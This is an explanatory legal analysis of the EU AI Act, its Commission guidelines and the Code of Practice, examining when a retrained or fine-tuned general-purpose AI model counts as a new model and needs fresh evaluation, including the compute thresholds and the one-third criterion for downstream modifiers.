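# When a Modified General-Purpose AI Model Must Be Evaluated Again under the EU AI Act

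## The law, the guidelines and the Code: what each one requires

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts take effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the general-purpose models underneath many of those systems. These are large models that produce text, code or images on request, and other companies build them into their own products.

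Developers train general-purpose AI models further after release, and outside companies fine-tune them, meaning they continue the training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Tests of the original model may then no longer be accurate for the changed one. The Act has no single rule for when somebody must test again, so the answer has to come from reading the Act together with the European Commission's guidelines and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). In the guidelines, the Commission, which is the EU's executive, explains how it interprets the Act's chapter on these models. The Code is voluntary and describes specific measures that developers can take to comply.

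### General-purpose models and models with systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative one. A model counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute) and it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP.

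The Commission chose compute because it reflects both model size and the amount of training data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. The Commission also concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets the numerical test but falls outside the definition because it can do only a narrow set of tasks, while a model below 10^23 FLOP falls within the definition if it turns out to be general.

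Some general-purpose models belong to a stricter class, models with systemic risk. These are risks specific to the most advanced models that can have a significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Article 51, in the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives two routes into the class:

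- The model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when the cumulative compute used for training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicative figure for a general-purpose model.
- The Commission designates the model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in an annex to the Act. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. A model below 10^25 FLOP can enter the class this way.

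Article 52 sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the Commission's published questions and answers. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

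Because the threshold applies to cumulative training compute, further training can trigger the presumption even if it hardly changes the model's capabilities. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and then trains it further with another 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies and the provider has to notify the Commission. If the model's capabilities have hardly changed, the provider could use that in its argument against classification.

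### What providers must do

A provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. Articles 53 and 55 contain most of a provider's duties. The last column of the table shows how their wording relates to later changes to the model.

| Duty | Who has it | Bearing on later changes |
|---|---|---|
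| Technical documentation for the authorities, including the results of the model's evaluation (Art. 53(1)(a)) | All providers, with an open-source exemption | Provider must keep it up to date |
| Information for companies that build the model into their systems (Art. 53(1)(b)) | All providers, with an open-source exemption | Provider must keep it up to date |
| Policy to comply with EU copyright law (Art. 53(1)(c)) | All providers | None stated |
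| Public summary of training content (Art. 53(1)(d)) | All providers | None stated |
| Model evaluation to the state of the art, including adversarial testing (Art. 55(1)(a)) | Providers of models with systemic risk | None stated |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks at EU level (Art. 55(1)(b)) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Covers risks from development, market release and use |
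| Tracking and reporting serious incidents (Art. 55(1)(c)) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Continuous by nature |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Art. 55(1)(d)) | Providers of models with systemic risk | None stated |

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find and reduce risks. The open-source exemption covers models without systemic risk that are released under a free licence, with their weights (the trained parameters), architecture and usage information made public. Under Article 54, providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, unless their model is open-source and has no systemic risk.

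Article 55 explicitly requires only providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models. Providers of other general-purpose models must document the results of their evaluations and keep that documentation current, but Article 53 does not require adversarial testing or an assessment of systemic risk. If they change a model, their immediate legal duty is to update the documentation. The harder question of when an old evaluation is no longer adequate arises mainly for models with systemic risk.

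Article 55 sets no timetable for evaluations, and nothing in Articles 51 to 55 makes an evaluation expire or requires a new one after a change of a particular size. The Act does have a similar concept for AI systems. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Chapter V has no counterpart for models. The guidelines and the Code fill this gap in different ways, but neither has the force of the Act.

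### How far each text binds

The Act binds everyone within its scope, and the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office.

The guidelines do not bind providers. In paragraph 9, the European Commission explains that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that every case still needs its own assessment. The Commission commits to basing its enforcement on the guidelines, which is reason enough for most companies to follow them. But a company that relies on a number in the guidelines has no guarantee that the Court would accept it.

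The Code is voluntary, so providers that sign it (Signatories) have the same legal duties as those that do not. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is published. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission then assesses.

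Harmonised standards give a provider more legal protection than the Code. Complying with one brings a presumption of conformity, so the authorities start by assuming that the provider has met the duties the standard covers. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and giving no such presumption. (The recital also cites Article 54(2) as a basis for relying on codes, but that paragraph concerns authorised representatives, so this is probably a slip for Article 55(2).) Following the Code is therefore evidence of compliance but not proof, and a Signatory that reassessed its model exactly as the Code prescribes could in principle still lose a dispute about Article 55.

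The guidelines explain which models the duties cover and who counts as the provider, so they contain the rule for outside companies that modify a model. The Code sets out the measures a provider takes once the duties apply to it, so it contains the rules for a provider that updates its own model.

### Dates of application, and the amendment of 2026

Article 113 of the *EU AI Act* made Chapter V apply from 2 August 2025 but held back Article 101, which contains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. That gave three dates:

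- From 2 August 2025, a provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market had to comply with Chapter V.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission could enforce the duties, including by fines. During the year in between, the European Commission promised, the AI Office would treat Signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.
- By 2 August 2027, providers must bring into compliance the models that they had placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

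The provider of a model released in the spring of 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. If the provider has since retrained the model heavily, the extra time may depend on whether the result is still legally the same model.

The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement date. It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the rules for general-purpose models. It leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, along with Article 101 and the provisions that fix the dates above. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the regulation neither suspends nor defers the duties for these models.

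It did make some minor changes. Under the old Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The new version removes that power, so the Code cannot become generally binding by that route. The Commission must still assess whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish its assessment. It also keeps its power under Article 56(9) to set common rules if no adequate code exists.

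The amendment also widens the AI Office's authority over AI systems. With some exceptions, the Office now has exclusive competence over a system built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both. A company that updates both its model and the chatbot built on it will often have the same supervisor for both.

None of this alters when a changed model needs a fresh evaluation.

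### Which version of the guidelines applies

The Commission held a public consultation on a working paper for the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025, showed an earlier version to the member states on 30 June, and published the final text, C(2025) 5045, on 18 July. The Code had come out on 10 July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

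The European Commission changed its position on several points between the working paper and the final text, as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025). One was the indicative compute threshold for a general-purpose model. The working paper had listed several example models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later decided that these were research models from universities and non-profits, unrepresentative of what the Act should cover, and updated the threshold.

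The guidelines have probably not changed since July 2025, although a legal update of 30 July 2026 by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026. That date is very likely a misprint, because the day and month match the original exactly and the firm describes no new content. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offered only the text of 18 July 2025 when an archive copied it on 1 May 2026. That copy predates the supposed revision, so it can't rule one out, and the Commission has always planned to update the guidelines as technology and the market develop. The 2025 text is the one to work from, but anyone about to make a costly decision based on it should check the Commission's page first.

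### Two questions to ask of any change

To apply the law, the guidelines and the Code to any change to a general-purpose model, a reader can ask who made the change and whether it undermines the existing risk assessment.

If the original provider modifies its own model, or someone else does so on its behalf, the original provider remains responsible for the duties. If an outside company modifies the model, that company may become a provider itself. Under the guidelines, this depends mainly on whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

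The earlier work remains valid unless the change undermines the risk assessment. The Code applies this test to Signatories whose models have systemic risk. Each Signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update it when that justification no longer holds.

An outside company might remove a model's safeguards using very little compute. This could invalidate the original assessment without making the company the provider responsible for producing a new one.

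## Who made the change, and is it still the same model?

When a provider retrains its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the retraining takes. An outside company that does the same work may become the provider of a new model. Who made a change is usually obvious, but it can be unclear, for example when a customer orders fine-tuning that runs on the provider's servers.

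### One model from the pre-training run onwards

A developer builds a model's general abilities in pre-training, a long training run on a very large dataset. It then refines the model in shorter rounds of further training, called post-training. Under section 2.2 of the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Everything the provider, or somebody acting on its behalf, does to the model afterwards is part of the same lifecycle, both before and after release.

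The one-third criterion therefore never applies to a provider's own updates. Orrick likewise says that later development by the original provider is "never a new model".

Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and later uses another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the original amount, to train it to write better software. An outside company that made this update would meet the criterion and probably become a provider. If the original provider makes it, it is legally still the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name.

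The Commission needed a rule because the Act's recitals refer to a model's lifecycle without explaining where it begins or ends. Recital 114 expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks continuously, along the whole lifecycle. The rule has these consequences for an update:

- **Documentation.** The provider keeps one set of documents for the model and revises it as the model changes.
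- **Copyright policy.** The policy applies for the whole lifecycle, and a provider may use one policy for all its models.
- **Summary of training content.** The guidelines leave it to the AI Office's template to specify when the provider must update it.
- **Systemic risk.** Assessment and mitigation continue throughout. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

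A provider of a model with systemic risk must therefore keep evaluating it after release. But the guidelines don't specify the intervals or list the key decisions, so they don't directly establish whether a particular update needs new tests. The Code has more detail for signatories.

Later training also counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so providers must track their compute throughout the model's lifecycle. A provider that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. An update that made the model match the most advanced models would almost certainly be a substantial change.

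A new large pre-training run starts a new model, which needs its own documentation and, where the stricter duties apply, its own risk assessment. The final guidelines imply this by linking a model's lifecycle to its large pre-training run. The consultation draft was more explicit.

### The compute test that the Commission dropped

In April 2025 the Commission was considering a compute test for original developers too. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the working paper for the consultation, divided a developer's releases into "distinct models" and "model versions". Another large pre-training run always produced a distinct model. A large enough modification by the same developer could also produce one, and the draft set two thresholds for this:

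- For the duties of all providers, the modification had to use more than a third of the compute that then marked a general-purpose model. That mark was 10^22 FLOP, so the threshold was about 3 × 10^21.
- For the systemic-risk duties, the modification had to change systemic risk significantly. The AI Office would presume this above a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^24.

Outside companies faced the same two numbers. Both were fixed amounts that took no account of the size of the model being modified. (Orrick's comparison describes the draft's test for outside companies as a third of the original model's compute, but the Commission adopted that formula only in the final text.)

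The table applies the draft and the final guidelines to a model with systemic risk that its provider originally trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In every row, the same provider does the further work.

| Further work by the provider | Draft: general duties | Draft: systemic-risk duties | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 10^21 FLOP | New version | New version | Same model |
| Post-training with 10^23 FLOP | Distinct model | New version, unless systemic risk changes significantly | Same model |
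| Post-training with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Distinct model | Distinct model, by presumption | Same model |
| Another large pre-training run | Distinct model | Distinct model | New model |

The draft would have been awkward to apply to large models. In this example, post-training with 10^23 FLOP, only 0.2% of the original compute, would have created a distinct model for documentation purposes, but the updated model could still have counted as a version of the old one for risk assessment.

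The draft would also have allowed reasons other than compute for reassessing a model. A distinct model would have needed a separate systemic risk assessment, but the AI Office added that a new version might need one too, and left the Code to specify when. The final texts kept this division of responsibility.

The AI Office had warned that this part of the draft was especially likely to change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines lists the groups invited to comment, including model providers, downstream companies, civil society and academics, but does not report their views on this test. The guidelines give no reason for removing the test.

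The European Commission later explained why it prefers the broad rule. In the frequently asked questions on its AI Act Service Desk, as of April 2026, it says that developers often make small changes after release. They also carry out larger rounds of post-training and market the result as a new model. The Commission finds it hard to draw a good boundary between changes that matter and changes that don't while the technology is still evolving. For legal certainty, it treats every version that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model "for now".

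This was partly a return to the position of the European Commission before the consultation, when it took the view in questions and answers that different stages of a model's development are not different models.

The Commission drew a boundary for outside companies in the same guidelines, so the difficulty of drawing one can't be the whole explanation. But an outside company has no duties under Chapter V unless it counts as a provider, so there has to be a test for when those duties begin. The original provider already has them, and if its model has systemic risk, it must keep assessing that risk whether or not an update creates a new model.

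Dropping the test therefore removed less protection than it might seem, but it made the law harder for outsiders to follow. Two releases with different names may be the same model, and the Commission accepts that finding out may require unpublished technical details about the training.

### Fine-tuning through a provider's interface

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them a copy. The customer decides what the new version is for, chooses the training examples, and uploads them through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). The provider runs the training on its servers, keeps the weights, and gives the customer access to the resulting version.

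The European Commission says in a footnote to the guidelines that identifying the modifier requires a case-by-case assessment. An important factor "may be" who controls the weights, and the Commission gives fine-tuning through an API as its example. In that arrangement, this factor suggests that the provider is the modifier. The customer would then not become a provider, however much training it ordered, and the fine-tuned version would fall within the lifecycle of the original model.

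A practical argument for this reading is that a provider that holds the weights can test the fine-tuned version and withdraw it. But a provider with thousands of such customers would be responsible for thousands of variants, and the guidelines don't explain how closely it must examine each one.

The footnote also allows the opposite result, because control of the weights is one factor among others and the Commission doesn't define control. A customer might design a large training programme and direct every step while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Or the weights might be stored in the customer's cloud account, encrypted so that the customer can't copy them. A company in either position would have reason to ask the AI Office before relying on the footnote.

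The case is much simpler when a company downloads openly released weights and trains them on its own hardware for its own purposes. The company made the change, so it has to check the one-third criterion.

The digital-policy project CADE has suggested a broader test in *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, its summary of a Commission FAQ. According to the summary, duties may depend on both the level of modification and "operational control over the resulting system". The April 2026 version of the Service Desk's answer on modifications refers only to a significant change in the model and the one-third criterion. Without the Commission's own wording, CADE's phrase is weak support for a separate test of operational control.

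### Contractors and partners

Under the guidelines, if company B develops a model on behalf of company A and A places it on the market, A is the provider. The same reasoning applies if a developer hires a specialist firm to update its model with post-training that uses 40% of the original compute. The firm is acting for the provider, so the one-third criterion doesn't apply and the model remains the same one.

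A contractor may also work for someone other than the original provider. Suppose a bank hires an engineering firm to retrain an openly released model, then offers the result to other banks under its own name. This is a downstream modification because neither the bank nor the firm is acting for the original provider. If the modification is large enough, the bank is probably the provider of the modified model, for the same reason as company A.

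Contracts don't always make the relationship this clear. The European Commission acknowledges that the company training the model may not be in charge of the training contractually, economically or technically. It looks at who has authority over the training, and treats contractual relations as one piece of evidence. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself.

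A close commercial partner that receives a model's weights and builds its own product from them is harder to classify, because it may share engineers and computing facilities with the original provider while pursuing its own plans. The guidelines' examples of providers don't cover this case or that of a subsidiary that retrains its parent company's model. In both cases, the classification would depend on whether the company was carrying out the original provider's project or its own.

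### Distilled, merged and further-trained models

The lifecycle rule works best when a developer pre-trains a model once and then refines it. The Commission names distillation, quantisation and merging as techniques that make it hard to tell one model from another.

Quantisation, the simplest case, stores a model's weights with less numerical precision so that the model costs less to run. If a provider quantises its own model, the work is later development of that model and stays within its lifecycle.

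Distillation trains a model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a parent model. If the provider trains the distilled model from scratch on a large dataset, that training looks like a large pre-training run of its own, which the guidelines define as foundational training on a large amount of data to build general capabilities. On this reading, the distilled model is a new model.

The other view has some textual support. In the annex on counting compute, the European Commission refers to a parent model used in distillation "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". So it accepts that a parent and the model distilled from it can be the same model in law. The Commission may have been thinking only of developers who train a later version of a model on an earlier version's outputs, but the text isn't limited to those cases.

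If a small model and the systemic-risk model it was distilled from are legally one model, the small one presumably shares the original's classification and duties. If they are separate, the Commission would look at the small model's own compute and capabilities, and that model might fall outside the stricter class. Neither the guidelines nor the Service Desk's answers resolve this.

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for example by averaging them. If a provider merges two versions that it derived from the same pre-training run, the result also descends from that run and is still the same model. If the original models come from separate pre-training runs, the merged model descends from two lifecycles. The annex explains how to count the compute in that case, but the guidelines don't specify whether the merged model counts as one of the original models or as a new one.

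Very long rounds of further training raise a similar doubt. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then continues training the same weights on a new, general dataset with another 6 × 10^25. Under a literal reading of section 2.2, the second run is later development of the same model because it comes after the original run. But it also resembles a foundational run and is three times the size of the first. The guidelines set no minimum size for a "large" pre-training run, and they don't state whether a run that starts from existing weights can begin a new lifecycle. Providers that want certainty would have to get it from the AI Office.

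### Updates to models released before August 2025

The lifecycle rule currently has its largest practical effect on models released before 2 August 2025. Article 111(3) gives their providers until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this extension to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle", including later updates. The Commission acknowledges in the Service Desk answers that a release now may still benefit from the extension.

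Four examples show how the dates work:

- A provider released a model in March 2025 and retrains it heavily for a release under a new name in November 2026. The new release comes from the same pre-training run, so the provider has until August 2027.
- A provider pre-trained a model in early 2025 but first released it in the EU that September. It gets no extension, because the date of release counts and not the date of training.
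- A provider released a model in March 2025 and replaces it in 2026 with one from a new pre-training run. The replacement is a new model and must comply from the start.
- An outside company takes a model from March 2025 and modifies it in 2026 with enough compute to become a provider. It probably gets no extension, since its modified model reached the market after the cut-off date. The guidelines don't discuss this case.

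The extension seems to apply even if the update makes the model much more capable. The guidelines don't directly address an older model that first passes 10^25 FLOP through further training in 2026, but read plainly, the Commission's sentence about the entire lifecycle would postpone the systemic-risk duties too. A provider could therefore delay those duties by building on an old pre-training run instead of starting a new one.

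Providers of older models are also permanently excused from retraining a model, or making it unlearn data, where this isn't possible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify these gaps in their copyright policy and training summary. A provider would struggle to claim the same relief for data added in a 2026 update, because it can record where that data came from as it collects it.

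## The one-third test for companies that modify someone else's model

A company that retrains another developer's model has duties under Chapter V only if it becomes a provider itself. No article of the Act defines when this happens. Recital 97 mentions that general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", and recital 109 limits a provider's obligations for a modified model to the modification. But recitals only help to interpret a law. Article 25, under which a company that modifies an AI system can become its provider, covers high-risk systems, not models.

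Hacker and Holweg conclude in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that some kinds of fine-tuning must make the modifier a provider, though they accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the point. They reject the other possible reading, that a modifier never becomes a provider, for three reasons. The original provider often won't know about the fine-tuning, so it would make little sense to put the duties on that provider alone. Recital 109 refers to obligations along the value chain, which implies more than one company. And if a company fine-tuned a model with systemic risk on hate speech, under that reading nobody would have to evaluate the much riskier chatbot that resulted.

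The Commission also thinks that some modifiers become providers, and section 3.2 of its guidelines explains which ones.

### The legal standard and its indicator

The European Commission counts a downstream modifier as a provider only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission relies on an analogy with the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

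The one-third criterion is an indicator of such a change. A modifier meets it by using more than a third as much compute as the original developer used for training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP.

The indicator and the standard can lead to different results. A modification that uses 1% of the original compute might significantly change systemic risk, for example by removing safeguards. Under the standard, the Commission could treat that modifier as a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also treats compute as only one of the criteria that could matter. A company that used 40% of the original compute but barely changed the model could argue that it is not a provider.

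The guidelines call the one-third criterion indicative and require a case-by-case assessment, so a modifier that uses less than a third of the original compute is probably safe but has no guarantee. The European Commission's general FAQ makes the criterion look like the whole rule, because it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third. The guidelines are also less explicit about exceptions here than in their section on what counts as a general-purpose model, where the Commission expressly allows them on both sides of the 10^23 threshold.

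The Act's definitions add two conditions. The modifier must place the modified model on the EU market, which can include using it internally if that use is essential to a service for third parties or affects people's rights. The modified model must also still be general-purpose. A company that uses half the original compute to turn a language model into a tool that can only transcribe speech probably isn't the provider of a general-purpose model, even though the change is very large.

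### When the modifier doesn't know the original compute

Many developers don't publish how much compute they used. The guidelines replace the one-third threshold with a fixed number if the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it either:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

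A modifier's threshold can be much higher if it knows the original model's training compute. Suppose a provider trained a model with systemic risk using 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A modifier that knows this figure has a threshold of about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, while one that can neither find out nor estimate it has a threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is fifty times lower. If both made the same change using 10^25 FLOP, or 2% of the original compute, only the second would meet the criterion and have to take on the systemic-risk duties.

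The first number is also strange on its own. A company could use 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to modify this model and still not meet the criterion, even though that is sixteen times the compute at which the Act presumes that a whole model has high-impact capabilities.

The fixed numbers come from the consultation, when the AI Office proposed fixed thresholds for every modification. The Commission made the general rule relative but kept fixed numbers for modifiers who can't calculate the share. In effect, the fallback treats a model of unknown size as if it were the smallest in its class.

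This usually puts a modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute at a disadvantage, so it has a strong reason to attempt an estimate. A well-supported minimum should be enough, because a company that used 10^25 FLOP is below a third if the original model used more than 3 × 10^25. The guidelines don't discuss this approach, but it's hard to see why the Commission would refuse it. The original provider could also remove the need for an estimate by disclosing the figure to its customers.

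A modifier that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model occasionally has a higher threshold than one that does. For example, if the Commission has designated a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP as having systemic risk, the threshold is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a modifier that knows the figure and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one that doesn't.

### Why the Commission chose a share of the original compute

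The Commission's argument for a relative threshold rests on compute being roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training data. Most modifications train the same parameters on some additional data. The parameter count therefore appears in both figures and cancels out, leaving:

modification compute / original compute ≈ additional data / original data

For ordinary further training of the whole model, a modifier therefore meets the one-third criterion if it uses more than a third as much data as the original developer did. If two models with 2 billion and 200 billion parameters both learned from 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the threshold for each is about 5 trillion more tokens. Under the draft's fixed threshold for general duties, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the limit would have been roughly 250 billion tokens for the small model and 2.5 billion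 for the large one.

The European Commission wants to treat models equally regardless of their number of parameters, and in particular to avoid discouraging companies from modifying small ones. The relative threshold does this, but it treats models differently depending on how much data they were trained on. For example, one anonymous model in the guidelines' annex has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, while another has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion. Further training on 5 trillion tokens would use about 42% of the first model's original compute but only 14% of the second's. A company that did this would therefore cross the one-third threshold and become the provider of the modified model in the first case but not the second.

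The Commission attaches duties to modifications of this size because it expects them to change a model's properties enough to matter to authorities and to companies building on the model, which justifies new documentation. It also thinks they will probably have used a lot of data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training content.

For models with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" from such a large modification. The original assessment therefore can't cover that change, and the modifier has to do its own. This division of work is sensible, but the guidelines offer no evidence that foreseeability depends on compute. A provider could probably predict the effects of long further training on ordinary text better than those of short training on an unusual dataset. The argument also holds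 only if the original provider assessed systemic risk, which the provider of an ordinary model has no duty to do.

The Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because few modifications currently meet it. It expects more modifications to qualify as companies use more compute to modify models. The AI Office assumed in the consultation draft that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk, but the Commission left that assumption out of the final text. The guidelines don't address the empirical question of whether small modifications are harmless.

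### What a new provider has to do

The consequences depend heavily on the original model. If it was an ordinary general-purpose model and the modified one is too, the new provider's duties cover only the modification:

- The technical documentation and the information for downstream companies need only describe the modification.
- The copyright policy and the public summary of training content need only cover the data used for it.
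- A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

A modifier that releases its model under a qualifying open-source licence does not have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. So for ordinary models, crossing the one-third threshold mainly adds paperwork about the change.

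If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier then takes on all the duties in Article 55, including model evaluation, and can't use the open-source exemption.

The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies usually reserve computing capacity well before a large training run, so the deadline may pass before training begins. In the notification, the company must estimate the compute to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the estimate. (These requirements are in paragraph 32 of the guidelines, although the guidelines cite paragraph 31 for them.) Companies submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform described on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

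A modifier that contests the classification could argue, for example, that the further training left its model far less capable than the most advanced ones. It can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

The final guidelines are less clear than the draft about how much of the model the new assessment must cover. In the draft, the AI Office said that the modifier's systemic-risk duties were "not limited to the modification conducted" and that the modifier should assess the modified model anew, taking account of any available information about the original. The final text lacks that sentence, and the European Commission's general FAQ describes the duties for significant modifications as limited to documenting the modification, without mentioning systemic risk. But the guidelines discuss that limit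 only under the duties for all providers, and they classify the modified model as a whole, so a modifier should expect to assess the whole model.

That could be difficult for a company that didn't build the original model. Providers must give downstream companies information such as the model's intended tasks, technical specifications and training data, but they don't have to include their own risk assessment.

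### When a modification takes the total past 10^25 FLOP

Another company's modification can also move an ordinary model into the systemic-risk class. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold, and another company adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The modification uses 37.5% as much compute as the original training, so the company meets the one-third criterion and becomes a provider.

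The ordinary threshold in Article 51 applies here, rather than the guidelines' rule for modified systemic-risk models, because the original wasn't a systemic-risk model. When a developer builds on existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total. That total is 1.1 × 10^25 in this case, which is over the threshold, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, unless it persuades the Commission that the model doesn't belong in the class. Its assessment may be the first of this model's systemic risks.

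Suppose the company instead adds only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the same model. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the systemic-risk threshold, but the modification uses 31% of the original compute, so the company doesn't meet the one-third criterion. This raises the question of who, if anyone, has to assess the systemic risk.

The guidelines don't address this case, so any answer is an inference from the text. The original provider doesn't seem to be responsible, because its model remains at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Commission counts later work as part of that model's lifecycle only if the provider, or someone acting for it, carries it out. The modifier isn't responsible either if the one-third criterion decides whether it is a provider. On that reading, nobody has to assess a model that the Act would presume to have high-impact capabilities.

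The AI Office's draft would have closed this gap with a second condition. A company that modified an ordinary model would have become a provider with systemic-risk duties if the original training and the modification together used more than 10^25 FLOP, and if the company knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, how much compute the original training used. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the risks, because the original provider had never needed to. The Commission dropped the condition from the final guidelines without giving a reason.

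The gap affects a narrow range of models. A modification using up to a third of the original model's training compute can take the total past the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the original used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original was already close to the threshold, even a small modification can take the total past it.

| Original compute (FLOP) | Addition that reaches 10^25 | One-third threshold | Additions that fall into the gap |
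|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 (67%) | 2 × 10^24 | None |
| 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 (25%) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2 to 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 (11%) | 3 × 10^24 | 1 to 3 × 10^24 |
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 0.5 × 10^24 (5%) | 3.2 × 10^24 | 0.5 to 3.2 × 10^24 |

The Commission could argue that the gap can be closed without changing the guidelines. The legal standard is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a modification that moves a model into the systemic-risk class seems to meet that standard. A modifier could answer that its model crossed a compute threshold but its capabilities hardly changed, and that the Commission considered a rule for this situation and left it out. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, but a provider must still carry out the duties, so the question of whether the modifier is a provider remains.

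The Commission's argument seems better, because the alternative would defeat the purpose of the threshold. But until the Commission or the Court confirms it, a modifier in this position can't be sure, and the safest course is to ask the AI Office before releasing the model.

If the modifier couldn't know or estimate the original compute, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply, and the modifier's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would far exceed it. The modifier would become a provider because it lacked the original figure, and for the same reason it couldn't tell whether the total had passed 10^25 FLOP.

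### Smaller modifications, and several in a row

It is also unclear who must ensure compliance for the much larger number of modifications that stay below the one-third threshold and far below 10^25 FLOP. Orrick, a law firm, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify this, and infers that responsibility probably stays with the original provider. If nobody updates the documentation, companies further down the chain may rely on a description that no longer fits the model.

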